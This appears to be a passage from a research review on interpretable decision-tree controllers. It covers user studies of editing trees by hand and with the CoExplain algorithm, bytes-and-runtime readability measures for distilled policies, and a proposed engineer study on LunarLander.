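Participants' opinions of their partners didn't always match the scores. In Forced Coordination, the network group scored significantly higher than the editing group, but the groups' ratings of the teamwork didn't differ significantly. In Optional Collaboration, editors found the teamwork more fluent than people with a hidden tree did.

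The results apply only partly to control engineering. The game's readings were all yes-or-no values, so participants never had to choose a threshold. Actions were whole tasks such as "get an onion", and a path planner handled the individual movements. Participants had little chance of making a mistake like lowering the small lander's root threshold from 12 m to 6 m instead of 7 m, a one-metre difference that makes the lander crash.

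However, participants could test an edit only by playing another round, whereas an engineer can run thousands of simulated landings before accepting one. Paleja and colleagues suggest adding simulation and verification to the editing interface. Engineers with such tools might do better than the participants did, even though their task is harder. The finding that viewing a tree without editing it didn't help seems more likely to apply to engineers, because a larger tree with numerical thresholds is harder to understand than one with three leaves.

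### Editing a tree together with an algorithm

People had trouble with numerical thresholds even in the much simpler tasks that Chen and colleagues used. In a preliminary study, 14 students built and revised trees without help. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, and help choosing thresholds was among the students' most frequent requests. Several abandoned a tree after a few rounds of small changes and started again.

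The researchers then built CoExplain, an editor in which a person and an algorithm change the same tree. The algorithm offers threshold updates and structural updates. A threshold update changes only the numbers in the tests, which are 12, 6 and 1 in the four-leaf example. A structural update can also add, remove or reorder tests and use other readings.

For both, CoExplain first converts the tree into an equivalent neural network. Each test becomes a pair of neurons, one for each outcome, and the threshold becomes a constant in both. A threshold update trains only these constants, and the user can lock any that should stay fixed. A structural update trains all the network's weights, including those of spare neurons that the original tree didn't need, and then fits a new tree to the network with CART. The training goal is to minimise

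L = L_data + λ_b · L_behaviour + λ_t · L_topology.

L_data measures errors on the training examples, and L_behaviour measures disagreement with the user's own tree. L_topology measures how much the new tree's shape differs from the user's, counted in insertions, deletions and changes. The user sets the weights λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, so a cautious user can ask for suggestions that stay close to the original.

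The main study tested the results on two datasets, one matching the model's training data and the other matching the guideline the participants had learned.

| Measure | Viewing only | Editing by hand | Editing with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the tree into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
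| Edits made | – | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Hand editing lowered performance on the original data by 19 percentage points. The average gain on the guideline data was 22 points, but the overall effect of the editing method on that measure wasn't statistically significant. The algorithm recovered about half of the loss on the original data and roughly halved the editing time. Whether the edits improved the model depends on which data better represent the cases it will be used on. Similarly, an engineer could edit a controller to match their beliefs about good flying but lower its return.

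The evidence comparing the two kinds of update comes from participants' comments. They liked threshold updates when they knew which reading mattered, such as maximum heart rate, but not the right number for it. They also liked round numbers, such as an age limit of 40 instead of 38. One participant rejected a large change to a cholesterol threshold because it looked wrong.

Participants had more mixed reactions to structural updates. Some found the new trees simpler, but one was confused when the algorithm swapped the order of age and cholesterol, and another objected that it had dropped bedrooms and bathrooms from a house-price tree. Users may have to reread the whole tree after a structural update, whereas they still recognise it after a threshold update.

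Participants accepted almost 90% of the algorithm's edits. The suggestions may have been good, but one person accepted a complete restructuring because they assumed the AI would produce something better. An engineer who accepted changes to a controller for that reason would be relying on a tree that nobody had read.

CoExplain would also need changes before it could edit a controller. It learns from examples with known right answers, and a controller's logs don't contain the right action for each state. An engineer could use a teacher's actions instead, but the updates would make the tree more like the teacher again and might undo the edit. The algorithm also scores each case separately, so it can't account for a changed action leading to different states.

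### Measuring readability without participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often count a tree's leaves or nodes instead. A count is easy to compare between trees, but it doesn't work across different kinds of policy. It also includes nodes that a person doesn't read when looking up an action, because they follow only one path.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that apply to any policy. The time a program takes to choose one action stands for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. For a fair comparison, all the programs must use the same simple language, so the researchers "unfold" each policy into plain Python that spells out every sum and comparison. Otherwise,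 the measures would partly reflect the software. In the INTERPRETER experiments, for example, the same trees ran several times faster as plain Python than in a standard machine-learning library.

The researchers distilled roughly 40,000 policies and compared the readability of trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small networks, using running time and program size as measures. Trees were more readable than networks when judged by running time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by program size. The program-size result supports Lipton's argument that a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact network.

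A calculation for LunarLander shows how the two measures can rank the same two policies differently. A network with two layers of four units has 64 weights and 12 constants, and uses all 76 numbers for every action. A balanced tree with 128 leaves has 127 tests but uses only seven of them for each action. The tree is therefore much easier to use for finding a single action by hand, although the network is shorter to read in full.

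By both measures, a small network offered the best combination of score and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. No kind of policy was best on every task, which is a good reason to measure readability instead of assuming that a tree is always more readable.

Neither measure reflects meaning, however. The repair to the Pong program only swapped one reading for another, so it removed a serious fault with almost no effect on either measure. A program with unlabelled readings would be about as long and as fast as one with clear names, but much harder to check. The two measures can rule out policies that are too long to read, but researchers still have to test people to find out whether they understand the rest.

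### No test with engineers on LunarLander

None of these studies tested engineers editing a LunarLander tree. Silva and colleagues trained LunarLander trees but used CartPole for their questionnaire, and Kohler and colleagues made their 2025 LunarLander measurements without participants.

Such an experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could plant a fault in a tree that otherwise lands well, such as a braking threshold that is too low for fast starts. All the engineers would get the simulator, but some would get the tree and others would get a controller they can't read. The researchers would record who finds the fault and test the repaired trees on starts the engineers had not seen.

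Each group would need more than the ten people Paleja and colleagues had. If nine of ten engineers who had the tree found the fault, and four of ten without it did, the difference would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.057, by Fisher's exact test). With 20 in each group, the same proportions would be clearly significant.
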